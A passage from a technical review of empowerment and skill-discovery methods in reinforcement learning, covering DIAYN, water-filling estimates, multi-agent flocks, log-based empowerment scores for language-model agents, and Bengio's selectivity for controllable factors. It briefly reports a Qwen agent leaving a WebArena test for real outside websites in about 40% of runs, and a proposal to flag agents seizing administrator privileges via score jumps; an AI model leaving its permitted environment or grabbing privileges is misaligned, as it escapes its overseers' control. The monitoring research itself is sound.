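The last term on the right rewards each skill for acting as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable.

*Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) explains that Variational Intrinsic Control produces skills that differ in where they end, while DIAYN's skills differ mainly in the route. Suppose two skills take different corridors to the same room. DIAYN can count them as different because each skill can be identified from its corridor. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out this case. Under the 2005 definition the two skills are the same, since only the final reading counts. A high DIAYN score is therefore weaker evidence of empowerment in the original sense.

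### Eight skills and a limit of three bits

Suppose a robot has eight skills and draws each with probability 1/8, so H(Z) is 3 bits. A classifier that always gives the correct skill a probability of 1 contributes log₂ 1, or 0, so the average reward is 3 bits. A classifier that ignores the state and gives every skill a probability of 1/8 contributes −3, so the average reward is 0. If the skills form four pairs and both members of a pair end in the same place, the best classifier can only narrow the skill down to two, so the average reward is 2 bits, the same as for four distinct skills.

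With eight skills, the robot's reward cannot exceed 3 bits, however large the world is. By comparison, an agent on an open grid with a horizon of ten steps can reach 221 cells and has 7.79 bits of empowerment. The robot gets the same 3 bits whether its skills end in eight neighbouring cells or at eight distant points, so once the classifier is perfect, going farther does not increase the reward.

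Adding skills raises the limit but makes the skills harder to tell apart. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also describes a chicken-and-egg problem early in training. The skills become diverse by following the classifier's output, but the classifier cannot learn to separate them until they are diverse.

Even a perfect score may reflect trivial differences. A robot could tilt its camera by one degree for the first skill, two for the second and so on, and a sensitive classifier would separate all eight skills. The calculation is correct because the robot's readings do differ, but few people would call these eight useful abilities. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) stresses that how well a classifier can separate skills depends on the observations it receives. For instance, giving the classifier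 a walking robot's joint positions can help the robot learn different gaits.

### Spreading a power budget over directions

In many physical systems, a small push has a roughly proportional effect, which makes it possible to estimate empowerment without a guesser. In *Efficient Empowerment*, Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015) modelled each next state as a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, so they could compare the outcomes of different actions with a formula instead of the sampling used in earlier work. In a simulated pendulum, empowerment was highest when the pendulum stood upright and still.

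A newer form of this approach handles long action sequences. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe it in four steps:

1. Work out how the system would move if the agent did nothing, and how much a small push at each moment would change the final state. A matrix F holds these effects.
2. Assume that the agent draws its pushes from a Gaussian distribution with an average of zero. A matrix Σ describes how much the pushes vary.
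3. Add noise to the sensor so that the capacity stays finite.
4. Limit the total power of the pushes to P, and find the Σ that gives the most information.

In bits, the result is:

E(s) ≈ max ½ log₂ ( |C F Σ Fᵀ Cᵀ + N| / |N| ), with tr(Σ) ≤ P

C selects the parts of the state that the sensor reads, N describes the sensor's noise, and tr(Σ) is the total power. The bars stand for the determinant, which here measures how widely the readings spread. The formula therefore compares this spread when the agent pushes and when there is only noise.

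*Water-filling* finds the best Σ. It first splits the agent's influence into independent directions. A direction with power p contributes ½ log₂(1 + p/d) bits, where d is the noise divided by the squared effect of a unit push, so directions with larger d are harder to control.

For example, a robot might push a trolley forwards, with d = 1, or sideways, with d = 4 because the same push moves it half as far. Its power fills the two directions like water in a tank whose floor has a height of 1 on one side and 4 on the other. Three units of water fill the lower side exactly to the level of the higher one, so a robot with a budget of 3 puts all its power into pushing forwards and has an empowerment of ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. With a budget of 27, the water rises to 16, so the robot puts 15 units of power into pushing forwards and 12 into pushing sideways. Pushing forwards then contributes 2 bits and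 pushing sideways 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits.

The calculation is fast, but it covers only the effects of small pushes. If a heavy door opens only when the robot shoves it hard, F doesn't include that effect, so the robot seems to have no influence over the door. The estimate can also be too high, for example if a wall would stop the trolley halfway. The number of bits also depends on the noise and power budget, so results are comparable only when those settings are the same.

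### When several agents share a world

Shah and colleagues extend the method to groups by treating the other agents' actions as extra noise. Each agent in turn finds its best distribution of actions given everyone else's, and the process repeats until the distributions stop changing. The result is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own distribution.

In the first experiment, an elastic tendon linked the tips of two pendulums. Each agent could turn only its own pendulum and sense only that pendulum's angle. When one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing its pendulum upright and hold the weaker agent's down. When the agents were similar in strength, both pendulums could stand upright, though each agent usually had less empowerment than a dominant agent did. In another test, the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own.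 The left-hand pendulum then swung upright in many cases where it could not have done so alone.

The other experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents that moved at a constant speed and tended to turn the way their neighbours were heading. With only this tendency, the whole flock soon moved in one direction, and average empowerment fell as the agents lost individual control over their headings. When each agent also steered to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

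Charlesworth and Turner (2019) simulated agents that tried to keep as many different future views open as possible. Their flocks stayed together and moved in the same direction, almost the opposite of the new study's result. Shah and colleagues emphasise that the choice of sensor matters. Charlesworth and Turner's agents saw their neighbours through a simple retina, while the agents in the new study sensed only their own heading. The methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the sensor's effect.

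For large groups, the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of agents, but distant agents hardly affect each other. In the flock, the average influence between agents in the nearest distance band was about 700 times that in the next one. The researchers suggest the calculation could ignore most pairs.

### Scoring language-model agents from their logs

A language-model agent reads text, such as a web page, and writes its next action, such as a click. Its possible actions and the pages it might see are hard to enumerate. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) estimate a quantity related to empowerment from logs of what such agents did.

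Their measure, *effective empowerment*, is the average mutual information between a single action and the state at a randomly chosen later time. The agent chooses actions by its own policy rather than from the distribution that would maximize this information, so the measure captures the influence the agent exercises, not the influence it could have.

Their algorithm, EELMA, works as follows:

1. Turn each observation and action into an embedding, a list of numbers from a pretrained language model that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
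2. Train a network to pick out the observation that really followed a given one from a batch that includes observations from other runs.
3. Train it to do the same when it also receives the action.
4. Subtract the score without the action from the score with it, and average the difference over the log.

If the action makes no difference to what happens later, knowing it doesn't help, and the estimate is about 0. The algorithm estimates the average of log₂ [p(o*|o,a) / p(o*|o)], where o is the current observation, a the action and o* the later observation. Each of the two training tasks gives a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low.

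Song and colleagues first checked the method on text versions of two puzzles. In one, an agent moved around a small grid with boxes, and in the other it solved the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves disks between three rods and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. Both were simple enough to calculate effective empowerment directly, and the estimates tracked the direct values with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two lists are in the same order.)

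They then described the same situations in varied wording. Counting each sentence as a separate state gave typical errors of 0.30 bits on the grid and 0.44 in the Tower of Hanoi, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for EELMA. EELMA did less well in another comparison, where varied wording reduced its average estimate for the Tower of Hanoi to 0.025 bits, against a directly calculated value of 0.295.

Several changes to the agents affected the score:

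- **Reasoning:** Without instructions to reason step by step before acting, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Memory:** Letting the agent see its previous three steps raised the score in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.
- **Model size:** Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher than smaller ones, but the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families showed no clear pattern.
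- **Difficulty:** With more boxes or disks, the agents used a smaller share of the empowerment available to them, which the researchers calculated with Blahut-Arimoto.

Task performance mostly changed in the same direction. Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this. Under some assumptions, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward. One assumption is that rewards are spread evenly over all states, but real tasks usually reward very few states.

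The researchers also tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Effective empowerment correlated strongly with reward on three of the four types of site, at 0.83 to 0.94. It showed no such relationship on the online shop, where the agents also had to reason about prices, and the correlation over all sites was only 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, correlated less with reward, at 0.16 for the best of them.

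On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents that use software tools, the overall correlation was 0.71 across only six combinations of model and task. Simply measuring the share of distinct states gave a correlation of 0.60. On airline tasks, larger models had higher scores and succeeded more often. On retail tasks, where nearly every attempt failed, smaller models scored higher because they invented many invalid commands. Each invalid command produced a different error message, so the agent's actions clearly affected what it saw next without helping the customer.

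A similar problem arose on WebArena's imitation of Reddit. In about 40% of its runs, one Qwen model left the test for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Reaching many different pages raised its empowerment score even though it failed its tasks. Song and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can have real control over things that are irrelevant to its task.

They also looked for moments when an agent gains access to more of its environment. In a modified shop-management site, the agent had to find a username and password on another page before it could log in. One version of GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored −0.094. The true value cannot be below 0, so the negative score is an estimation error, and the gap between the two scores is more informative than either number. The researchers suggest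 using jumps in this score to flag an agent that is taking over administrator privileges, without having to list every dangerous action.

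## Bengio's proposal to find the factors an agent can control separately

### Learning from experiments

An empowerment of 2 bits can come from controlling a lamp and a door with two states each, or one lamp with four settings. In three papers from 2017 and 2018, Emmanuel Bengio, Valentin Thomas, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues proposed letting the agent experiment to find out which. A robot with no concept of a lamp can still press a switch, push a door and record which parts of the scene change independently of the others.

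Bengio and colleagues hypothesised that some of the factors behind an agent's observations are independently controllable, meaning that for each of these factors there is a policy that changes it alone and a learned feature that tracks it. They give the example of an object that the agent can push around or pick up. When it does, the object's position in the image changes, while other objects usually stay where they are.

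The group acknowledged that this may seem a strong assumption about the world, but saw it as a way to narrow down a learning problem that otherwise has too many solutions. Thomas and colleagues later made the stronger assumption that an agent can control most of the factors in its environment independently of one another. The factors found this way may not be the true causes of the observations.

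### Why an autoencoder does not separate factors

Training an autoencoder with encoder f and decoder g reduces the average of ½‖s − g(f(s))‖², which is half the sum of the squared differences between the pixels of the original image s and those of the rebuilt image g(f(s)).

The formula shows why this error cannot separate the lamp and door from their sum and difference. Let T be that remixing, or any other reversible one. With T added to the end of the encoder and its inverse T⁻¹ to the start of the decoder, the rebuilt image is:

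g(T⁻¹(T(f(s)))) = g(f(s))

The image and the error are unchanged. Limiting the number of features doesn't help, because the sum and difference of the lamp and door values take up two numbers, just as the separate values do.

Other methods, such as variational autoencoders, assume that the factors vary independently in the data, which can be wrong. If people usually switch on the lamp when they open the door, the two are correlated in the data, even though a robot could operate each separately.

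### Selectivity

Bengio and colleagues therefore gave each feature its own policy and scored the policy on how far it changed that feature alone. If an action a in state s leads to state s′, the selectivity for feature k is:

sel(s, a, k) = E[ |fₖ(s′) − fₖ(s)| / Σⱼ |fⱼ(s′) − fⱼ(s)| ]

The top of the fraction is the change in feature k, and the bottom is the total change in all the features. E is the average over the possible next states.

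Suppose a robot is in a room where the lamp is off and the door is shut. One feature is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 otherwise, and the other is 1 when the door is open and 0 otherwise. The robot can press the lamp switch, push the door open, pull a cord that turns on the lamp and opens the door, or wait.

| Action | Change in lamp | Change in door | Selectivity for the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |
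| Pull the cord | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Push the door | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0/0, undefined |

The formula gives no score for waiting, but a programmer could set the score to 0 or add a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.01, the switch scores 0.99, the cord scores just under 0.50 and waiting scores 0.

Whenever any feature changes, the selectivities for all the features add up to 1, so a policy can raise its own feature's share of the change only by lowering the others'. Because the score is a share, it doesn't depend on the total size of the change.

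Selectivity can distinguish the two encoders that are equally good for an autoencoder. If the features are the sum and difference of lamp and door, pressing the switch changes both by 1 and scores 1/2. Pushing the door also scores 1/2. Pulling the cord scores 1 for the sum, because the difference stays at 0, but no action in this state changes the difference alone. The best total over both features is 1.5, compared with 2 for the encoder that separates lamp and door. This result depends on the available actions. For a robot that could only pull the cord, selectivity would not favor separating the two.

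### Training the features and the policies together

Selectivity alone gives the encoder no reason to record anything the agent can't control. The researchers therefore combined it with the autoencoder's error in a single objective, which training makes as small as possible:

E[½‖s − g(f(s))‖²] − λ Σₖ E[Σₐ πₖ(a|s) sel(s, a, k)]

Here πₖ(a|s) is the probability that policy k takes action a in state s, and λ sets how much selectivity counts compared with accurate rebuilding. If both encoders in the lamp example rebuild the room perfectly, the objective can fall to −2λ with separate features but only to −1.5λ with the sum and difference.

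The training algorithm in *Independently Controllable Factors* goes as follows:

1. Take an observation from the environment.
2. Adjust the encoder and decoder slightly to rebuild it more accurately.
3. For one feature, let its policy choose an action, and calculate the selectivity from the observation that follows.
4. Adjust the encoder so that the same action would change this feature more and the others less.
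5. Adjust the policy so that actions with high selectivity become more likely.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each of the other features, then return to step 1.

For step 4, the program can directly calculate how a small change in the encoder would affect the score. It cannot do this for the policy in step 5, because the score also depends on how the environment responds. The researchers instead used REINFORCE, a standard method that raises the probability of the chosen action if it scored above a baseline, such as the average score, and lowers it if it scored below.

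For example, the lamp's policy might press the switch half the time and pull the cord half the time. A press has a selectivity of 1 and a pull 0.5, so the average is 0.75. Pressing becomes more likely because it scores 0.25 above the average, and pulling becomes less likely because it scores 0.25 below.

Steps 4 and 5 reinforce each other. At first the features are arbitrary and the policies choose almost at random. If one feature happens to respond slightly more to the switch, its policy starts pressing the switch more often, which gives the encoder more chances to link the feature to the lamp. In an early test, Bengio and colleagues found that each policy quickly settled on a single action while its feature came to respond to that action.

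The March 2017 paper used the logarithm of selectivity as the reward, and the August version used selectivity itself. The natural logarithm is 0 for a perfect score and −0.69 for a score of 1/2, but minus infinity for a score of 0, so a policy that changed only other features would receive an infinite penalty. Both papers describe *directed selectivity*, which removes the absolute value from the numerator. A policy then has to increase its feature, not just change it, so moving left and moving right count as different skills.

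### A moving square and two digits

In the first experiment, the agent saw a 2-by-2-pixel square on a 12-by-12 grid and could move it up, down, left or right. The researchers trained an encoder with four features using directed selectivity. Two features came to track the square's vertical position and the other two its horizontal position, although the program never received either coordinate. A plain autoencoder rebuilt the images just as well, but its features did not match the coordinates.

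Each coordinate therefore had two features, one that rose as the square moved one way and one that rose as it moved the other. If both vertical features change by the same amount when the square moves up, that action scores at most 1/2. The experiment found the right coordinates, but the features did not change strictly one at a time.

The method also worked when the agent's control was unreliable. With probability p, the simulation ignored the chosen action and either left the square in place or moved it at random. The researchers still recovered both coordinates with p as high as 0.5, using a smaller learning rate. If the simulation replaces every ignored action with one of the four moves at random, then at p = 0.5 the square still moves in the chosen direction 62.5% of the time and in each other direction 12.5% of the time, so the chosen action keeps the best average score.

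Bengio and colleagues also tried a set of eight actions, including two identical ways of moving down, a diagonal move and changes to the square's colour. The two identical actions had the same selectivity, so the policy for moving down could use either.

In another experiment, the researchers left out the autoencoder and trained on selectivity alone. The scene had two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the agent could move each digit in four directions. The first digit was always odd and the second always even, so the program could tell them apart. For each of the four coordinates, two per digit, at least one feature varied almost linearly with it. Selectivity alone was therefore enough to find the factors, though training took longer than with an autoencoder.

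The agent controlled everything that moved in these scenes. *Disentangling Controllable and Uncontrollable Factors of Variation by Interacting with the World* (Sawada, 2018) added obstacles that moved at random. A plain autoencoder reconstructed both the agent's object and the obstacles, while a model trained with selectivity reconstructed only the agent's object. The absolute correlations between the selectivity model's features and the object's coordinates were still high, at roughly 0.83 to 0.99.

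An agent that has to avoid obstacles needs to represent them too, so Sawada added a second encoder for everything the agent couldn't control. When both encoders were trained from scratch, they often divided the scene incorrectly, and the object the agent could control might end up in the encoder meant for obstacles. Sawada solved this by first training the object's encoder alone with selectivity. In a later goal-reaching task, the pretrained pair needed fewer steps than the selectivity model alone or the pair without pretraining.

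### From numbered features to vectors

A numbered list of features works if the scene always has the same objects. In a real room, objects come and go, so feature 3 might refer to a cup in one scene and a chair in the next. Bengio and colleagues connect this to the *binding problem* in cognitive science, the question of how a mind keeps track of which properties belong to the same object. For example, features for red, blue, circle and square cannot distinguish a red circle and a blue square from a red square and a blue circle.

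The August paper partly addressed this by representing each factor as a vector φ, a list of numbers that stands for a change the agent could make. A generator network takes the encoded scene h and random noise z, and outputs φ. In a room with a light switch, one draw of the noise might give a vector for turning on the light. A single policy network takes φ and chooses actions to make that change. The researchers described this as an attempt at the problem of varying objects and said that a fundamental difficulty remained.

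The 2018 paper scores a factor by comparing it with other factors the generator might have produced in the same scene:

S(h, φ) = E[ log ( A(h′, h, φ) / E_φ̃[A(h′, h, φ̃)] ) ]

Here h′ is the encoded scene after the agent acts, and A measures how well a factor matches the change from h to h′. The denominator is the average match over the alternative factors φ̃. A policy scores well if an observer could recognise its factor from the change.

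Thomas and colleagues used two versions of A. One multiplies the corresponding numbers in φ and in the change h′ − h, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with 0. The other is a Gaussian curve:

A = exp(−‖h′ − h − φ‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 when the change matches φ exactly, and falls as they differ.

Suppose an agent's two features are its horizontal and vertical positions, and the generator is equally likely to produce left, right, up or down. The agent draws "left", or (−1, 0). The table gives its score for three outcomes, using σ² = 2, which follows from the researchers' rule for two features.

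| What happens | Score with products | Score with the Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Moves left | 2 bits | 0.63 bits |
| Moves left and down | 1 bit | 0.55 bits |
| Stays put | undefined | 0 bits |

With products, a move to the left gives a match of 1 for "left" and 0 for the other three factors. The average match is 1/4, so the match for "left" is four times the average and the score is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The diagonal move matches "down" as well as it matches "left", so the score drops to 1 bit. With the Gaussian, staying put matches all four factors equally, so the score is 0 without a special convention.

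### MazeBase and three-step policies

The researchers tested the vector version in MazeBase, a collection of ten simple two-dimensional games. They used the games to learn which changes the agent could make, rather than to win. The agent was a red circle in a 64-by-64-pixel image and could move anywhere except onto orange blocks. To make the task harder, they added a second "up" action and an action that moved the agent down and left at once.

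They sampled 1,000 changes and found four main clusters, one for each direction. Both "up" actions fell into the same cluster. The diagonal move did not form a clear cluster because "down" and "left" already accounted for it. The two features indicated the agent's position, with a gap only where a block stood.

The features could also be used for simple predictions. When the researchers added the vector for a move to the encoded scene and decoded the result, they got an image of the agent in its new position. They could also break down the difference between a start and a goal into single moves. These predictions covered only what the agent directly controlled, so they left out other agents and anything that moved by itself.

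The policies described so far lasted only one step. In 2018, Thomas and colleagues trained policies that lasted three steps, along with a network that predicted the final encoded scene from the first one and φ. The network correctly predicted the outcome in the example they show, and the φ vectors separated several kinds of change.

In a five-step example, one vector seemed to represent moving down two squares and then flipping a switch repeatedly. When a random action moved the agent off the switch, the policy moved it back and continued, so the factor covered more than a fixed series of movements.

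With the longer policies, the generator also often produced only some of the possible changes, a problem known as *mode collapse*. Training did not reliably fix this, even though it lowers the best achievable score, since two equally likely factors can give at most 1 bit while four can give 2. Thomas and colleagues called their algorithm unstable. Policies that were meant to stay varied often settled too early on a single action, and the system's many parts needed a lot of tuning. The researchers also suspected that requiring the factors to be independent was too strict.

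Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues judge that the 2018 method had limited success in aligning its features with the true coordinates of a grid. Their own method compares the effect of each action with the effect of doing nothing, for which selectivity is undefined. For example, a lamp might have one switch for power and another for colour. Comparing the power switch with doing nothing reveals the on/off factor, even if the lamp sometimes flickers or changes colour by itself.

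The most difficult test was a game with a key and a locked door. In it, the features matched the true factors with an average score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The strongest unwanted match averaged 0.25, where 0 is ideal. Part of the shortfall comes from the door's position, which the agent cannot control and the method is not designed to separate.

### Selectivity as a bound on information

The log-ratio score has a precise connection to mutual information. Averaged over the factors that the generator produces, it cannot exceed I(φ; h′ | h), the information that the chosen factor and the next features share. Thomas and colleagues prove this in three steps:

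1. Mutual information is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between what an observer would believe about φ after seeing h′ and before seeing it:

   I(φ; h′ | h) = E[ D( p(φ|h′,h) ‖ p(φ|h) ) ]

2. A formula by Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan gives a lower bound on any such divergence. For any positive function A:

   D(p ‖ q) ≥ E_p[log A] − log E_q[A]

3. Let p be the belief after seeing h′ and q the belief before, and average over all outcomes h′. The right-hand side becomes the average log-ratio score:

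   I(φ; h′ | h) ≥ E[S(h, φ)]

The bound relies on a guess about which factor the agent was following. This guess plays the same role as the guesser that Mohamed and Rezende trained to estimate empowerment. We get it by multiplying the initial probability of each factor by its match A and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The bound is exact only when the guess gives the true probabilities.

In the example with four directions, the outcome always reveals the factor, so the mutual information is 2 bits. The version with products reaches this value, but the Gaussian version gives only 0.63 bits because its curve is so wide that the wrong factors also match fairly well. In practice, the program estimates the average match from a batch of 256 or 1,024 factors that includes the one it followed. This limits the estimated score to 8 or 10 bits respectively, even if the mutual information is higher.

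Summing the mutual information at each step over a whole run also gives the directed information from factors to features, because the program samples each factor independently of the earlier ones.

Mutual information can be high even when the features are mixed together. Remixing them reversibly leaves I(φ; h′ | h) unchanged, for the same reason it doesn't affect the autoencoder's error. Rotating the features and factor vectors together also leaves both versions of A unchanged. The vector score therefore separates directions of change, which need not line up with individual features. In the MazeBase experiment, horizontal and vertical movement were at right angles to each other, which is the kind of separation this score can produce.

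*Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses mutual information in a way that does depend on the individual factors. It divides each skill into parts and assigns each part to one factor of the state. It rewards a part for sharing information with its own factor and penalizes it for sharing information with the others. If a part determines whether the robot presses the switch, it shares 1 bit with the lamp and none with the door. If it determines whether the robot pulls the cord, it shares 1 bit with each, so with equal weights the reward and penalty cancel out. This method needs a state that is already divided into factors, whereas the methods in the 2017 papers were meant to find that division.

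The original selectivity score also gives a bound in bits. Sawada shows that a suitable choice of A turns the log ratio into a function of selectivity. With K features, each equally likely to be the one whose policy the agent follows, the result is:

E[ log₂ ( (1 + K × sel) / 2 ) ] ≤ I(k; h′ | h)

k is the index of the chosen feature, and sel is the share for a single outcome, before any averaging. With two features, the left side is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits, at perfect selectivity and 0 bits at a selectivity of 1/2. This form also avoids taking the logarithm of 0 when a policy changes only other features.

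### Why this information cannot exceed empowerment

Thomas and colleagues do not compare their bound with empowerment, so the following comparison is an inference from the two definitions.

Suppose the agent starts in a fixed state s, draws a factor φ, and commits to a sequence of n actions A. The world then moves to a state S′, which the encoder turns into features h′. Each variable affects the next one only through the step between them:

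φ → A → S′ → h′

The *data-processing inequality*, a standard theorem of information theory, says that information can be lost along such a chain but never gained. The features cannot reveal more about the factor than the state they came from does. That state, in turn, cannot reveal more about the factor than about the actions, because the factor affects the world only through them. Empowerment is the largest value of I(A; S′ | s) over all ways of choosing the actions, so it is at least as large as the value for the actions that the factors happen to produce:

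I(φ; h′ | s) ≤ I(φ; S′ | s) ≤ I(A; S′ | s) ≤ Eₙ(s)

In the room with the cord, the robot has four actions with four different results, so its one-step empowerment is 2 bits. It has learned one policy for the lamp and another for the door, both perfectly selective, and follows each half the time. Each policy leads to a different outcome, so the mutual information between policy and outcome is 1 bit, and the bound from selectivity is 0.58 bits. The robot still uses only half of its empowerment, because neither policy pulls the cord or waits.

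The inequality also holds on average when the encoder gives the same features to several starting states. The generator's only inputs are the features and random noise, so given the features, its choice of factor is independent of the exact state. Conditioning on the exact state therefore cannot reduce the information between factor and outcome. The average of I(φ; h′ | s) over those states is at least as large as I(φ; h′ | h), and average empowerment is at least as large as the average of I(φ; h′ | s).

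The information a factor shares with outcomes must be compared with the agent's empowerment over the same horizon and the same outcomes. If a factor determines the agent's route, for example, the information it shares with the path could exceed the agent's empowerment over its final position. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) describes mutual information between skills and later states as a variant of the 2005 empowerment measure, although methods differ in which states they count.

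The actions must also be open-loop. One-step policies always meet this condition, because the agent has no time to respond before the action ends. A longer policy can exceed the limit if it uses feedback, as the one that returned to the switch did. For instance, when the wires may be crossed, factors for turning the lamp on and off can share 1 bit with the lamp's final state, while open-loop empowerment is 0 bits.

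For policies that use feedback, the corresponding limit is closed-loop empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a parallel result for a person who pursues a hidden goal. The goal affects the path of states only through the person's actions, so the information it shares with that path cannot exceed the directed information from the actions to the path. That directed information cannot exceed the person's closed-loop empowerment. The same argument applies if a factor replaces the goal. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) instead defines empowerment as the most information that any set of skills, including skills that use feedback, can share with the final state. Under that definition, the factor's information about the final state cannot exceed empowerment, because the factors' policies are one such set of skills.

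## Whether the factors found are the world's causes

### A lever that moves two platforms

Bengio and colleagues' method finds factors that an agent can change separately. Whether these factors also have separate causes in the world depends partly on which controls the agent has.

Suppose a warehouse has two lifting platforms at heights x and y, each with its own motor, so one can break down while the other keeps working. A robot has a lever that raises both platforms by one metre. If the robot's features are x and y, pulling the lever changes each by 1, so each has a selectivity (its share of the total change) of 1/2. If the features are x + y and x − y, pulling the lever changes the sum by 2 and leaves the difference the same, so the sum has the maximum selectivity of 1.

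The learner can therefore use x + y as a single feature. If the platforms start level and only the lever moves them, this feature is enough to reconstruct the scene, since each height is half the sum. Nothing in the robot's observations would indicate that there were two motors until one of them failed.

With only one action, the selectivities add up to 1 for any set of features, so the total is the same for both pairs. Sawada uses a logarithmic version of the score, ln(1/K + share) for K features, which does distinguish them. The two heights score 0 each, while the sum and difference score 0.41 and −0.69, for a lower total. But 2x − y and 2y − x also change by 1 each, so they score the same as the true heights. The logarithmic score is highest for any pair of features that split the change equally, whether or not they match real objects.

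Giving an agent more controls can make the wrong features look better than the right ones. Suppose the robot also has a lever that raises the first platform and lowers the second by the same amount. The table shows the best total selectivity for each pair of features.

| The robot's controls | x and y | x + y and x − y |
|---|---|---|
| A lever that raises both | 1 | 1 |
| That lever, and one that moves them in opposite directions | 1 | 2 |
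| A separate button for each platform | 2 | 1 |
| Both levers and both buttons | 2 | 2 |

The platforms and motors are the same in every row, so the factors reflect the robot's controls as well as the world. A robot with two levers can still plan well using the sum and difference, because each lever changes one of them. Its predictions go wrong when something else acts on the platforms, such as a repairer who stops one motor.

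### Causes that no action reaches

An agent cannot control the weather and often cannot control other agents. Selectivity rewards the learner for leaving such things out. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp while a second feature tracks whether it is raining, and the rain starts or stops in half of all steps. Switching on the lamp then has a selectivity of 1 half the time and 1/2 the other half, for an average of 0.75. Without the rain feature, it would score 1. The need to reconstruct the image rewards the learner for including things it cannot control, but in Sawada's tests the model trained with selectivity still omitted the moving obstacles.

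Sawada's second encoder, for everything outside the agent's control, has its own decoder. Each of the two decoders produces an image, and training reduces the error of their sum:

‖x − [g_c(f_c(x)) + g_u(f_u(x))]‖²

Here x is the observed image, f and g are the encoders and decoders, and c and u stand for controllable and uncontrollable. The error depends only on the combined image, so it is the same no matter which decoder produces which object. Selectivity applies only to f_c, and without pretraining it was not enough to assign the objects correctly.

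An assignment can be wrong even when correlations are high. In a test with several obstacles and no pretraining, some features in the controllable encoder had correlations of 0.996 with the object's position, yet the other decoder drew the object. The relevant correlations were about 0.97 to 0.99 after pretraining among the obstacles, but only about 0.74 to 0.90 after pretraining in an empty scene, because the encoder had never learned to ignore obstacles.

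The method separates what the agent controls from everything else, but it has no equivalent of selectivity for separating the other causes from each other. If rain and a passing person both change the scene, the second encoder may mix them. Sawada found that its features were independent and took this as a good sign, but independent features need not correspond to separate causes.

### Why observation alone cannot separate factors

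Suppose two quantities that nobody controls, x and y, vary independently along identical bell curves centered on zero. Then (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 also vary independently along the same bell curves. A program that sees only images cannot determine which pair produced them, so the features it learns may be mixtures of the actual causes.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this problem is general. Take any two or more independent factors z with a probability density. There are infinitely many reversible functions f for which:

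1. f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
2. Each new factor depends on every old one, so that ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j at almost every point u.

If the factors don't follow bell curves, one can still mix them by reshaping each into a bell curve, rotating them together and reshaping them back. A decoder that first undoes this mixing produces the same distribution of images from the mixed factors as the original decoder does from the original ones. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not help tell the two sets of factors apart.

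The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible world without further assumptions, but a method could still succeed in worlds with a known structure if it makes suitable assumptions about that structure. Locatello and colleagues therefore tested how well existing methods worked in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, applying six methods to seven sets of images, with six settings for each method and 50 random starting points for each setting.

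How well a model separated the factors seemed to depend more on its random starting point and settings than on the choice of method. Some models separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those models without knowing the true factors. They also found no evidence that separated features let a program learn later tasks from fewer examples, which was one of the main reasons for wanting them.

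These models saw only images. A robot can also see what changes when it acts.

### What interventions add

Yoshua Bengio returned to the problem with new co-authors in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022), which examines when a program can provably recover hidden factors from experiments. Some of the program's images come from ordinary observation, and others from interventions that hold one factor at a fixed value. The program doesn't need to know which factor was fixed, or at what value.

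The main result rests on three assumptions:

- The function that turns factors into images is a polynomial of finite degree, and different factors always give different images.
- The factors fill a region with some volume, not just a line or a surface.
- While one factor is fixed, the others still vary in every direction.

The program trains an encoder and a polynomial decoder, of the same degree as the polynomial that generates the images, until they rebuild every image. This rules out most ways of scrambling the factors. Suppose there is one true factor z and the image contains terms up to z². The decoder then has terms up to ẑ², where ẑ is the learned feature. If ẑ contained a z² term, ẑ² would contain z⁴, which the image doesn't. So ẑ can only be a multiple of z plus a constant. With several factors, the same reasoning gives ẑ = Az + c, where A is an invertible matrix that can still mix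 the factors and c is a constant.

The interventions remove the mixing. Suppose an experimenter holds the first platform's height, x, at 3 metres while the second platform's height, y, varies. The program searches for a combination of its features, αx + βy + c, that stays constant over these images. Since y varies, β must be 0, so the combination depends only on x. A second experiment that fixes y isolates y in the same way.

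The program recovers the factors, but not their order, scale or zero point. For example, it might list the second platform first and give its height in feet from the ceiling. The researchers also prove results for weaker kinds of data. All four results below assume polynomial images.

| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Observation only | Any reversible linear mixing, plus a shift |
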